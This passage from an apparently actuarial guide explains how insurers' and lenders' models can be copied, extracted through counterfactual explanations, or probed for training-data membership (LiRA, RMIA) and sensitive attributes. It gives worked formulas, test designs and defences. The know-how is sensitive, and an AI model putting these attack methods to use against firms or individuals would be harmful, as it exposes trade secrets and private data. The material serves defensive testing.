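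Adding noise to quotes also costs the insurer money. Suppose half the quotes on a £500 policy are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that 6% of people buy at the higher price and 14% at the lower. The average policy sold brings in £490, and the lost £10 is a fifth of a £50 margin.

### How insurers copy one another's tariffs

Insurers routinely collect competitors' quotes when setting prices, so actuaries can observe this exposure in the market. Someone trying to copy a tariff from quotes faces harder problems than noise. *Analysing competitor tariffs with machine learning* (2015), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, lists several. An outsider does not know which variables the tariff uses, how it groups them or which of them interact. The tariff may also use purchased data such as creditworthiness, and the displayed premium may be the sum of several formulas. Milliman concluded that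 recovering the exact formula is often virtually impossible.

The consultancy therefore settled for an approximation. It gathered 20,000 motor quotes from a website and fitted an ensemble of decision trees to the total premium. The average error on held-out quotes was 4%. Half the estimates fell within 3.2% of the true premium, about 95% fell within 10%, and 0.7% were off by more than 20%. These figures are old, cover one unnamed tariff, and come from a firm describing its own method. A pricing team today would have better software and could collect quotes at lower cost, so I would not treat 4% as the lowest error a copier can achieve.

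Fischer (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement via Active Learning in Non-Life Pricing*, used a simulation to compare strategies for choosing which quotes to collect. Fischer fitted a boosted tree model to the premiums of a Spanish motor portfolio and treated it as the competitor's tariff. A simulated scraper (a program that collects quotes automatically) could request 5,000 profiles a week for ten weeks. Some strategies took a starting profile and varied one factor at a time, as in the ten-quote example. Another strategy, which drew 90% of its requests from real policies in the portfolio, beat all of these. Real customers differ in many ways at once, so their quotes reveal interactions that varying one factor at a time misses.

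The comparison somewhat favours the real policies, because Fischer measured accuracy on 5,000 other policies from the same portfolio. The simulated tariff also explained only 79% of the variation in actual premiums, so it was smoother than the real one. Even so, the result matters for detection, because a sweep that prices the same driver at every age from 18 to 80 looks odd in a quote log, while requests based on real policies look like ordinary customer requests. An established insurer already has thousands of suitable profiles to use in such requests.

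A copy can remain useful after the tariff changes. When Fischer raised the simulated prices for young drivers by 20%, a scraper that kept its old quotes and added new ones could end up more accurate than one that started again, because most of the old quotes were still correct.

Copying a tariff costs far less than buying market data. At the script costs assumed earlier, 20,000 quotes cost £300. Burning Cost estimates that licensed market data costs roughly £50,000 to £150,000 a year. It also reports that one supplier, Consumer Intelligence, tracks more than 600,000 prices a day under agreements with insurers. Insurers that have signed such agreements have already given up some of their tariffs' secrecy.

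### From premiums to claims

An insurer can also learn something about competitors' claims from their prices. In *Market-based insurance ratemaking* (ASTIN Bulletin, 2025), Goffard, Piette and Peters developed a method for insurers entering a market where they have no claims history. The researchers collected 1,080 quotes for dogs from five French pet insurers in May 2024, with 90 quotes for each of 12 combinations of breed and age.

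The method works backwards from the premium. It starts with a guess at the claim frequency and the typical claim size for one kind of dog. Simulating claims from that guess gives the expected payout, or pure premium, for each policy on sale. For example, a policy that covers 80% of vet bills with a €30 deductible and a €1,800 limit pays €770 on bills of €1,000.

Next, the method links the pure premiums to the prices actually charged. Each insurer's loading is secret, so the researchers assume only that a policy with a higher expected payout should cost more. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. If three policies have pure premiums of €100, €150 and €200 but sell for €180, €260 and €240, the last two prices are in the wrong order, so the fit gives both policies a price of €250. The method keeps a guess if the fitted prices are close to the real ones and the implied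 loss ratios (expected claims divided by premium) lie mostly between 40% and 70%. It then draws new guesses near the ones it kept, tightens the standard and repeats.

For a four-year-old female Australian Shepherd, one version of the model gave 0.31 claims a year, annual vet costs of about €239 and an average loss ratio of 62%. A second version, with a different distribution of claim sizes, fitted slightly better and gave 0.16 claims a year and costs of €225. A third fitted less well and gave 5.3 claims and €423. The quotes are therefore more useful for estimating total cost than for splitting it into frequency and severity. The 40% to 70% range is also an assumption, and a wrong range would bias the results. All three versions fitted the real quotes much less closely than the method had fitted simulated ones, which the researchers attribute to simplifications in their model.

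Goffard and colleagues doubt that the method would carry over easily to motor or home insurance, where tariffs have many more variables. Burning Cost suggests using it in British motor insurance only to check the overall price level. But an insurer selling a simple product should assume that its published prices reveal part of its claims experience.

### Copying a tree from its explanations

A lender that explains its decisions gives extra information to anyone trying to copy its model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that an attacker can copy a decision tree or random forest exactly by using optimal counterfactual explanations. The attack requires a system that, for any application, returns the closest application that would have had a different result, and that can restrict this search to a region the attacker specifies.

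Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose debt ratio is at most 40% or whose income is above £70,000. Incomes run from £0 to £100,000 and ratios from 0% to 100%, and we measure distance as a share of each range. The attacker always queries the model at the centre of a region.

1. The centre of the whole space is an income of £50,000 and a ratio of 50%. The lender refuses, and the closest accepted application has a ratio of 40%. The attacker divides the space there.
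2. In the lower region, the centre has a ratio of 20% and the lender accepts. No application in the region would have a different result, so the attacker marks all of it "accept".
3. In the upper region, the centre has a ratio of 70% and the lender refuses. Within this region, the closest accepted application has an income just above £70,000, so the attacker divides the region at that income.
4. The part with lower incomes contains only refusals.
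5. The part with higher incomes contains only acceptances, and the copy is complete.

The attacker has found both rules in five steps and knows that there are no others. Fitting an ordinary surrogate never gives that certainty.

In the worst case, the number of steps grows very quickly. If input i has sᵢ thresholds, the attack may need 2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… − 1 steps. Two inputs with nine thresholds each give 199, and five such inputs give 199,999. The forests that Khouna and colleagues tested were far easier to copy. Forests of 5 to 100 trees took about 74 to 148 queries on average, and those with 100 trees took about 130. Adding trees made little difference because many of them repeat the same distinctions. However, these forests used COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records, with only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no. The theory also covers boosted trees, but the experiments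 did not test them.

### The reasons lenders actually give

A lender gives its reasons, such as high debt relative to income, only after refusing a real application. The reasons cover only that application and contain no thresholds. Nobody can ask the lender for the nearest acceptable application with an income between £70,000 and £85,000. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer the kind of explanation the tree attack needs.

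Their own experiments used SHAP and LIME, two common methods for ranking the inputs that influenced a decision, which gives something closer to a list of reasons. The researchers took an existing attack that uses these rankings to choose which input to vary next, and replaced the rankings with random choices. Across six datasets and five types of model, average fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP rankings than with random choices, and 0.64 points lower with LIME rankings, so neither helped overall.

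LIME also reports the range into which each value falls, and those ranges did help attackers, by up to 41 points. But hiding the ranges gave little protection, because by default they are quartiles of some background data, and attackers with similar data could calculate their own. These results assume that the attacker sees the model's probabilities and knows what type of model it is. None of the datasets came from a lender, although one concerned personal income.

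By contrast, a single counterfactual explanation with exact figures can reveal how a lender trades income against debt, as well as a point exactly on the cut-off, even without the special search. The refused business borrower on the scorecard has an income of £30,000 and a ratio of 30%. If income is scaled by £200,000 and the ratio by 100 points, as in the earlier gradient attack, and the purpose stays fixed, the closest acceptable application has an income about £19,000 higher and a ratio about 7.1 points lower. On a linear model, the shortest route to the boundary changes each input in proportion to its coefficient. The scaled changes are in the proportion 4 to 3, so the scaled coefficients are too.

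A counterfactual that changes only one field reveals less. For example, "You would have qualified with an income of £59,600" gives one threshold that would otherwise take about eleven queries to find. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, describes an earlier experiment on income data in which a surrogate reached about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries with counterfactuals.

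Making the counterfactuals less exact doesn't reliably make a model harder to copy. It defeats the tree attack, but Khouna and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates usually learned more from approximate counterfactuals than from optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

### Running a copying test

The tester can work offline, calling the firm's own scoring function and keeping only the outputs that an outsider would receive according to the exposure map. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting a single result. A tester might fit surrogates after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using both queries that vary one factor at a time and realistic customer profiles. To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, the tester should run the same attack with and without it.

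A poor copy can still have high fidelity. In the earlier sample of 10,000 loans, the lender refused 1,300, so a surrogate that accepts every application has a fidelity of 87%. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the lender on 500 loans, and if the lender refused all 500, the surrogate gets 38% of the refusals wrong. The report should therefore give agreement separately for refusals and for applications near the cut-off. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on random combinations of inputs as well as realistic ones, because a copy can match the model on typical customers and still miss its rare branches.

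A copy of a tariff should be compared with what a competitor could already predict from its own prices and any data it can buy. If those predictions have an average error of 6%, and 20,000 quotes reduce it to 4%, the firm should value the improvement of two percentage points rather than the whole tariff.

### What a copy can cost

Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 drivers the same £500 annual premium. Half of them cost £360 a year in claims and half cost £440. Expenses are £50 per policy, so the insurer makes an average of £50 per policy, or £500,000 in total. A competitor can tell the two groups apart, and a copy of the tariff shows it that both pay £500. It therefore offers the lower-cost group a premium of £480, and 3,000 of them switch.

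| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Average claims cost | £400 | £417 |
| Profit per policy | £50 | £33 |
| Total profit | £500,000 | £230,000 |

The insurer has lost 30% of its customers and 54% of its profit. To restore the £50 margin it must charge £517, which gives the remaining low-cost drivers another reason to leave. If they all go, the premium has to rise to £540.

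Each lost driver had contributed £90, but the exposure table for the imaginary group used the average of £50 for its 4,000 lost policies. At £90, the annual loss is £360,000. This raises the money score from 1 to 2 and the total from 6 to 12, the same total as misstated parking.

The copy caused only part of this damage. The competitor's better knowledge of claims would have won it some of these drivers anyway, and it mainly used the copy to find out how small a discount would be enough. A competitor without that knowledge gains less from a copy and risks giving larger discounts than it intends. Suppose it aims to undercut the insurer by 2% using a copy with an average error of 4%, and customers always choose the cheaper quote. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it wins about two-thirds of the customers, but mostly those whose premiums the copy underestimates. Its average discount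 on the policies it sells is therefore 4.7%, or about £24, instead of the intended 2%, or £10.

For a lender, the larger danger is that a copy makes evasion easier. An attacker can run a long search, like the one against the Luxembourg overdraft model, on the copy without sending the lender any trial requests.

### Choosing defences

Limits on requests give a tariff only modest protection, but they are worth having because they also hinder the theft of personal data. No workable limit stops a copier who needs ten quotes, and one who needs 5,000 a week can make ten requests from each of 500 accounts or addresses. Oksuz and colleagues point out that watching for high volumes becomes less useful as attacks need fewer queries. On a comparison site, the insurer may not see who is asking. Insurers also have another reason to identify scrapers, because scrapers' quotes distort the data on how many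 customers buy.

Coarser answers protect lenders' models better than insurers' tariffs. An eligibility checker can show "likely" or "unlikely" instead of a percentage, and applicants lose little. An insurer has to quote a price, and rounding it does little to prevent copying. Rounding a £500 premium to the nearest £10 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.6%, so a single pair of quotes still gives a relativity to within about 0.8%. Showing only the total premium helps more. Milliman expected separate models of the three parts of its premium to be more accurate, and a copier can fit those only if the insurer itemises the price.

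Decoy profiles can help prove that a competitor copied a tariff. The insurer picks, say, 20 combinations of answers that no real customer has, and moves each price up or down by 3% at random. If a competitor's prices later show the same direction in at least 17 of the 20, the probability of that many matches by chance is about 1 in 780. A copier who uses real policies never requests the decoy prices, so this method would not detect the copying. Where the law requires insurers to charge the rates they have filed, the filing would have to include the altered prices.

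Contract terms deter companies with a reputation to protect, but not copiers whom the insurer cannot identify. Burning Cost reports that all four major British comparison sites prohibit automated scraping, but it considers manual collection legal. An insurer can also limit queries and ban model building in its agreements with brokers and software partners.

Lenders have the least freedom to limit explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand a meaningful explanation of an automated decision about them. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The evidence from Magara and colleagues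 suggests that a lender would gain little by withholding a list of reasons. A sensible policy is to give every refused applicant the true reasons, offer counterfactuals only to verified applicants, and round the figures in those counterfactuals. Meeting a rounded target must still lead to acceptance, or the lender will mislead applicants.

Some tariffs are not secret. Many American states require insurers to file their rates, and much of each filing is public. ZestyAI's *Pet Insurance Grows Up* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells software to insurers, drew on 3,481 rate and form filings from all states. An actuary should check what the firm has filed before paying to protect its tariff. The parts worth protecting are those that neither a filing nor a quote reveals, such as a driving score from a telematics device.

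Defences against copying also affect people who test tariffs in the public interest. Consumer groups, journalists and academics look for discrimination by requesting quotes for pairs of customers who differ in one respect, such as their postcode. If the quotes are exact, one pair shows the difference for that profile. With 5% noise in the quotes, they would need about 50 pairs to measure it to within 1%, as a copier would. Software that looks for queries varying one factor at a time will flag these auditors but miss a competitor that submits real policies. An insurer that uses such software should give auditors a registered route with exact prices and an agreed number of queries. The pricing team should not decide who may use it.

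## Testing whether a model reveals who is in its training data

Unlike copying a tariff, which harms the firm that built it, a membership attack harms the people whose records the firm used to train its model. The attacker already has someone's full record, usually including the outcome, and learns only whether the firm trained the model on it. The harm therefore depends on what being in the training data implies about that person.

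| Training data | What membership reveals | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants declined for life insurance | An insurer refused this person, probably because of their health | High |
| Defaulted loans, used to predict recoveries | This person defaulted | High |
| Policyholders with one illness | This person has the illness | High |
| All loans accepted by one lender | This person borrowed there | Moderate |
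| A national credit bureau's files | This person has used credit | Almost none |

Most American adults have a credit file, so an attacker can guess that a given adult is in the bureau's data and usually be right without querying any model.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that this limits the danger in general. If a dataset covers a whole population, membership is trivial. If it covers only a sample, an attacker who knows a few facts about someone cannot be sure the matching record belongs to them. The argument is weaker for the first three rows of the table, where every member shares the sensitive fact. An actuary should fill in such a table before planning any test, and spend most of the effort on models built from groups whose members would want to keep their membership private.

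### From the loss threshold to RMIA

A model usually fits the records it was trained on slightly better than other records. The simplest attack uses only the loss on each record, which for a classifier is minus the log of the probability the model gave to what happened. The attacker guesses that everyone with a loss below some threshold was in the training data. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020) analyses this attack in detail.

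If a borrower defaulted and the lender's model gave them a 19.8% probability of default, the loss is −ln(0.198) = 1.62. If a second borrower repaid and the model gave them a 95% chance of repaying, the loss is 0.05. The threshold attack will class the second borrower as a member of the training data and the first as a non-member. But the second borrower would have had a low loss whether or not the lender had trained the model on their loan, so the attack mostly measures how predictable each borrower was.

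The tester can train shadow models on random samples of similar data, and so knows who was in each sample. In the original version of the attack, the tester then uses the shadow models' outputs to train a second model to tell members from outsiders, and applies it to the real model's outputs. This method still uses one general rule for everyone.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, makes a separate comparison for each person:

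1. Draw many random samples, each with half of the available records, and fit a shadow model to each one using the firm's own method.
2. For the person in question, separate the shadow models whose sample included their record from those whose sample did not.
3. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives to the person's true outcome, and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is closer to a normal distribution than p itself.
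4. Calculate the mean and variance of φ in each group, and φ for the real model.
5. Calculate Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out), where N is the normal density, and flag the person if Λ exceeds a threshold.

For the defaulted borrower, suppose the shadow models trained without the loan give an average φ of −2.2 (a default probability of 10%), those trained with it give −1.4 (19.8%), and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups. The real model also gives −1.4. The likelihood ratio is exp(0.8² / (2 × 0.3²)) = 35, so this output is 35 times as likely if the loan was in the training data as if it was not, although the loss threshold classified the loan as outside the training data.

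An offline version of LiRA trains shadow models only on data that excludes the person's record, then measures how unusual the real model's answer would be for an outsider. Here the answer is 2.67 standard deviations above the outsiders' mean, and an outsider would get an answer at least that high 0.4% of the time by chance. The offline version saves an attacker from training new models for every target, and Carlini and colleagues found that it detected at most 20% fewer members than the online version at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

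LiRA works best with dozens or hundreds of shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a cheaper attack called RMIA, which also compares the person with other people. For a record x, it divides the probability that the real model gives to the true outcome by the average that a few reference models give to it. It does the same for many comparison records z, and calculates

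score(x) = share of records z for which [p(x)/p̄(x)] / [p(z)/p̄(z)] ≥ γ,

where p is the real model's probability, p̄ is the reference models' average and γ is a constant of at least 1. If half the reference models included the borrower's loan, p̄(x) is about 14.9% and the ratio is 0.198/0.149 = 1.33. If the borrower's ratio is at least as high as those of 990 out of 1,000 comparison records, the score with γ = 1 is 0.99. With that setting, flagging everyone who scores 0.99 or more should give a false positive rate of about 1%.

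RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 on a standard image dataset with one reference model, compared with 0.53 for LiRA. With 254 reference models, both had an AUC of 0.72. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also report that RMIA beat the other attacks on boosted trees.

### What the tester needs

| Attack | Extra models to train | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | None | The real model's probability for each record, and the true outcome |
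| Original shadow-model attack | Several to hundreds | Similar data and a second model to classify the outputs |
| LiRA | 64 to 256 | Similar data and the firm's fitting method |
| RMIA | 1 to 4 | The same, plus a few thousand comparison records |

A firm already has all of this. If a boosted tree model takes two minutes to fit, 256 shadow models take about eight and a half hours, and the same set can be used to test every customer in the data.

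The test should assume an attacker who knows the fitting method and holds data of the same kind. Outsiders will rarely have both, but a former analyst or a supplier's employee may. Attacks also improve after a model is released. LiRA, for example, found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. Starting with a strong attacker also saves work, because if that attack fails, weaker attacks of the same kind are likely to fail too. If it succeeds, the tester can repeat it with only the information an outsider would have.

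Tests can also overstate how much a model reveals. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that a tester normally draws every shadow sample from the same finite dataset. The samples overlap, so the shadow models vary less than they would with fresh data, and members look easier to tell apart from outsiders than they are. When each sample contains half the records, the measured variance can be about half the true variance. In that case, a true AUC of 0.69 would appear as 0.76. The simplest correction divides the measured variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N is the size of the whole dataset. It overcorrects when part of the variance comes from randomness in the fitting.

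### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues ran several attacks on the same image classifiers. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
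| Shadow models, aimed at unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the lowest accuracy, but it can identify members with confidence, which the first two can hardly do. The loss-threshold attack was most certain about the 1% of images with the lowest loss, yet only 48% of them were members. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, since images with a very high loss were never in the training data.

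Yeom and colleagues measure an attack's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Advantage can mislead when a tester reports it without the false positive rate. An attack that correctly flags 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members has an advantage of 20 percentage points, but being flagged is weak evidence that a person was in the training data.

Averaging over people also hides risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack's true positive rate averaged 4% but was 99.9% for one record. The person behind that record would learn very little about their own exposure from the average, so the tester should also report the most exposed records. Measuring such a low false positive rate for a single person takes thousands of shadow models. The tester can use less computation by estimating each person's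 AUC from the normal curves that LiRA has already fitted, as Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ²_in + σ²_out)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A single test run, however, is a poor way to list exposed customers. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that the records LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates changed considerably when they retrained the models with different random seeds. Ranking people by likelihood ratio was more stable.

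### What a positive result means for one person

Even when an attack flags someone with high confidence, the probability that they were in the training data depends on how likely that was before the attack. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It is 20 times as likely to flag a member of the training data as a non-member, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 20.

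| Probability before the attack | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% |

In the last row, if 10,000 out of a million adults are in the training data, the attack flags 200 of them and 990 people who are not, so five in six of its flags are wrong. The first row might apply to an attacker who knows that a colleague applied for life insurance and that the insurer declines half of applicants with the colleague's medical history.

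These figures also assume that the attacker has set the threshold correctly. Jebreel and Sánchez required the attacker to set it using shadow models, because an outsider cannot check it against the real training data. The false positive rates then missed their targets. If the false positive rate is really 0.3%, a flag multiplies the odds by less than 7, and the 50% prior becomes 87%. The researchers also found LiRA much weaker against models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. Three of their four datasets contained images, and the fourth contained shopping records.

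In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as a real threat only if at least 95% of the candidates it flags are members when 10% of all candidates are. To meet that standard, a flag must multiply the odds of membership by at least 171, so an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% must find about 17% of all members. This standard is reasonable for proving membership but strict for assessing harm, because an employer who comes to believe that a job applicant has a 17% chance of serious illness, instead of 1%, may act on the suspicion. The report should therefore state the multiplier, with two or three plausible priors, and let the privacy officer judge the consequences.

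### The largest test on tree models

Most research on membership attacks uses neural networks and images. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, studied models that lenders and insurers are more likely to use: single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees fitted with XGBoost. They ran LiRA on 73,610 combinations of model type, dataset and settings. For each combination, they split the data randomly ten times, attacked the resulting models with 100 shadow models and averaged the results.

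Risk rose with the depth and number of trees and fell as the minimum leaf size increased. A deep tree with small leaves can give one person a nearly unique prediction. For XGBoost, the attack's AUC had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the model's accuracy on training data but only 0.27 with its accuracy on test data. Choosing the model that predicts best therefore doesn't avoid the risky settings, but it doesn't require them either. In one case, excluding the riskiest random forests lowered the best available AUC for predicting the outcome by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

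The settings ranked similarly by risk across datasets. The researchers used one dataset to derive simple rules for identifying the riskiest fifth of settings, then tested the rules on the other five. On average, the rules correctly classified 91% of single trees, 95% of random forests and 94% of XGBoost models. Calling every model safe would have been right 80% of the time, so the rules improved on that baseline by 11 to 15 percentage points.

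For XGBoost, the main rule classes a model as high-risk if it has at least 15 trees, the trees are at least five levels deep and the "minimum child weight" is 1 or 2. With 75 or more trees, a weight of 4 is also high-risk. Actuaries should be careful about applying these thresholds directly, because the largest ensemble in the study had 100 trees and commercial models often have several hundred. In a classifier, each record also adds only p(1 − p) to the weight, where p is its predicted probability, so the weight is not a count of people. A minimum weight of 4 allows a leaf of 16 borrowers when half of them default, but requires about 84 when 5% default.

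Preen and Smith also tested the finished models with checks that statistical agencies have long used on tables and regressions. They checked whether the number of records exceeded the number of fitted parameters by at least ten, whether only a very small group of people shared any one prediction, and whether the model ever predicted an outcome with near certainty. Models that failed these checks nearly always leaked some information under the LiRA attack, but so did many that passed. The checks take little computing and can justify rejecting a model, but passing them does not show that a model is free of leaks.

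Few of the attacks could identify individuals with confidence. Only 451 of the 73,610 results were statistically significant at a false positive rate of 1%, and 97 at 0.1%. At the 95% confidence level, up to 5% of combinations, or about 3,700, can appear significant by chance, so even those 451 are weak evidence that the particular models reveal who is in their training data.

The low counts do not show that the other models were safe, because the datasets were small. Most were medical, and three of them had 583, 1,177 and 1,776 patients. With 500 outsiders to test on, a false positive rate of 0.1% amounts to half a false positive, so an attack has to do extremely well to be distinguishable from luck. When the researchers instead compared the attack's highest-ranked records with its lowest-ranked ones, the top group nearly always contained significantly more members. Many of these models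 did leak information about membership, but there were too few data to show whether an attacker could use it against a particular person. A lender with 100,000 loans can measure this much better, because keeping 10,000 of them out of the training data would allow ten false positives at a rate of 0.1%.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are newer and a greater concern. They learn general patterns from millions of simulated tables. A firm then supplies its own records, with their outcomes, as "context", and the model uses them to predict new cases without any fitting. This is quick and often accurate, but the customers' records, or something computed from them, stay in the system and influence every prediction.

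In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) ran LiRA against TabPFN to find out which records were in its context. The attacker saw predicted probabilities but could not alter the context.

| Data | Records | Attack AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.66 | 4.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 0.63 | 8.6% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 0.58 | 3.8% |

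A separate experiment on the German loans gave an AUC of about 0.76 and a true positive rate of 10.9%, so the results for such a small dataset are not very stable. On these figures, a flag multiplies the odds that a borrower was in the data by between 5 and 11. When the attacker saw only the predicted class, the true positive rate on the German loans fell to 1.7%, so a lender that returns only a decision reveals less. When the attacker could add 20 copies of the borrower's record with the wrong outcome, the rate rose to 99.8%, but an ordinary applicant cannot write to the lender's data.

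Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, looked at individual records instead of averages. They used health data on pregnant women and recent versions of both models. The attack had access only to the models' predictions, and for the most exposed record it was right almost 100% of the time.

Some firms also retrain a foundation model on their own tables, which changes its internal parameters. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) tested at the software company SAP whether such a model memorises its training records. They gave the retrained model a context made of copies of one record, each with a different outcome, so that it could identify the correct outcome only from memory. They found moderate signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67.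 These signs appeared when they trained on a single task and repeated the same small batches many times, and largely disappeared under realistic training. *Tab-MIA* (2025) found that language models also memorise tables well enough for membership attacks to work.

German Credit is the only lending dataset among these measurements, and none of them uses an insurer's policy data. An insurer should run its own test before putting customers' records into a foundation model's context. Until then, it should assume that the model can reveal whose records are there.

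### Why an ordinary tariff leaks little

A regression with few parameters and many policies can store little information about any one person. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is enough to make membership attacks work, and that in some cases the attacker's advantage is directly proportional to the amount of overfitting. In a least-squares regression, one can calculate a single person's effect as their leverage, which is the weight their own outcome has in the model's prediction for them. The average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of records.

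The imaginary group has 200,000 motor policies and a tariff with 361 parameters, so the average leverage is 0.18%. If 8% of drivers claim £5,000 each, the average cost is £400 and the standard deviation is £1,356. Including a driver who claimed raises that driver's predicted cost by 0.18% of £4,600 (the claim minus the average cost), or £8.30. But the same prediction would differ by about £58 (£1,356 × √0.0018) from one random portfolio to another, and an outsider cannot separate the two effects. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack would find about 0.16% of the drivers in the training data who claimed. A flag would raise the prior probability that a driver is in the data from 1% to 1.6%.

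This is an average, and some policyholders have far more leverage. If a tariff has a separate level for a rare vehicle with only 21 policies, each driver's claims have a weight of 1/21 in the estimate. By the same rough calculation, if the test flags a driver in that group who claimed, the odds that the driver is in the training data rise by a factor of about nine. If a level contains a single policy, its relativity reproduces that driver's claims, and anyone who sees the factor table knows that such a driver exists. Very large claims have a similar effect. Before releasing a regression, the actuary should list the levels with the fewest policies and the records with the highest leverage, which most statistical software can report. GLMs behave similarly, with weights that depend on the fitted values.

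For other models, a quick first check is to divide the loss on test data by the loss on training data. Jebreel and Sánchez found that this ratio was strongly related to LiRA's success. A model with a test loss of 0.185 and a training loss of 0.180 has a ratio of 1.03 and needs less attention than one with losses of 0.19 and 0.09, whose ratio is 2.1.

Adversarial training, which hardens a model against evasion, can raise its privacy risk. Yeom and colleagues found that on an image benchmark, an attack on adversarially trained models could predict with up to 90% accuracy whether an image was in the training data. A model that passed a membership test before adversarial training therefore needs another one afterwards.

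### What a null result shows

Suppose LiRA flags none of 1,000 members at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders. We can then be 95% confident that the attack's true positive rate is below about 0.3%, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a member by at most about three on average. This is a good reason not to sacrifice accuracy for more protection if the model barely overfits, has no tiny groups and was trained on a large dataset.

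A test that finds little leakage does not prove that the model is safe. Zarifzadeh and colleagues treat any attack's result as a lower bound on what a model leaks, since a better attack may find more. Only a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy gives an upper bound. The average may also hide one or two exposed people, and the result applies only to the version of the model the firm tested.

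A supplier's training code could be written to make a model reveal who is in its training data. Yeom and colleagues built a training program that hid exact membership information in a model's answers for an attacker to recover, with very little loss of accuracy. The model need not overfit, so a test that looks for unusually good predictions on the training data could miss the hidden signal. No case of this is known among lenders or insurers, but a firm that buys a model built from its customers' records should find out who wrote the training code and who can change it.

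## Recovering sensitive attributes and whole records

Attribute inference starts from a record with a field missing, whereas a membership attack starts from a complete record. The attacker, who also knows something about the model's output for that person, tries each possible value of the missing field and picks the most likely one. Reconstruction is more ambitious because it recovers the records of people the attacker may never have heard of.

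### Working out who smokes from a premium

Suppose a 40-year-old pays £24 a month for £200,000 of life cover over 20 years. A colleague who knows the age, cover and term sees the payment on a bank statement and gets two quotes from the insurer's website, £12 for a non-smoker and £24 for a smoker.

The match isn't conclusive, because insurers also charge some non-smokers more for a medical condition. The colleague should therefore weigh how common each answer is as well as how well it explains the premium, and choose the value t that maximises

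Pr(t | known fields) × Pr(y | t, known fields),

where y is the premium. Suppose 12% of people of that age smoke, 90% of smokers pay the standard smoker price, and 5% of non-smokers pay double because of their health.

| Missing value | Share of people | Chance of paying £24 | Product | Probability after seeing £24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 12% | 90% | 0.108 | 71% |
| Non-smoker | 88% | 5% | 0.044 | 29% |

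The other 29% is little comfort to the customer, because in those cases they have a condition serious enough to double the premium. The premium reveals smoking because the insurer charges smokers more, so it makes no difference whether the customer's record was in the training data. A tariff taken from a published mortality table would reveal just as much.

### The warfarin study

The best-known early attack of this kind came from medicine. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used data from 2,644 patients to fit a linear regression that predicts the dose. They assumed an attacker who had the model and knew a patient's actual dose and background, but not the patient's genes.

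The attack runs every combination of possible values for the unknown fields through the model. It weights each combination by how common its values are and by how likely the model is to make an error equal to the difference between its predicted dose and the patient's real dose. It then adds up the weights for each genetic variant to find the most likely one. For the gene VKORC1, the attack was right for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For a second gene, CYP2C9, it did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75% of patients.

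### Telling leakage from imputation

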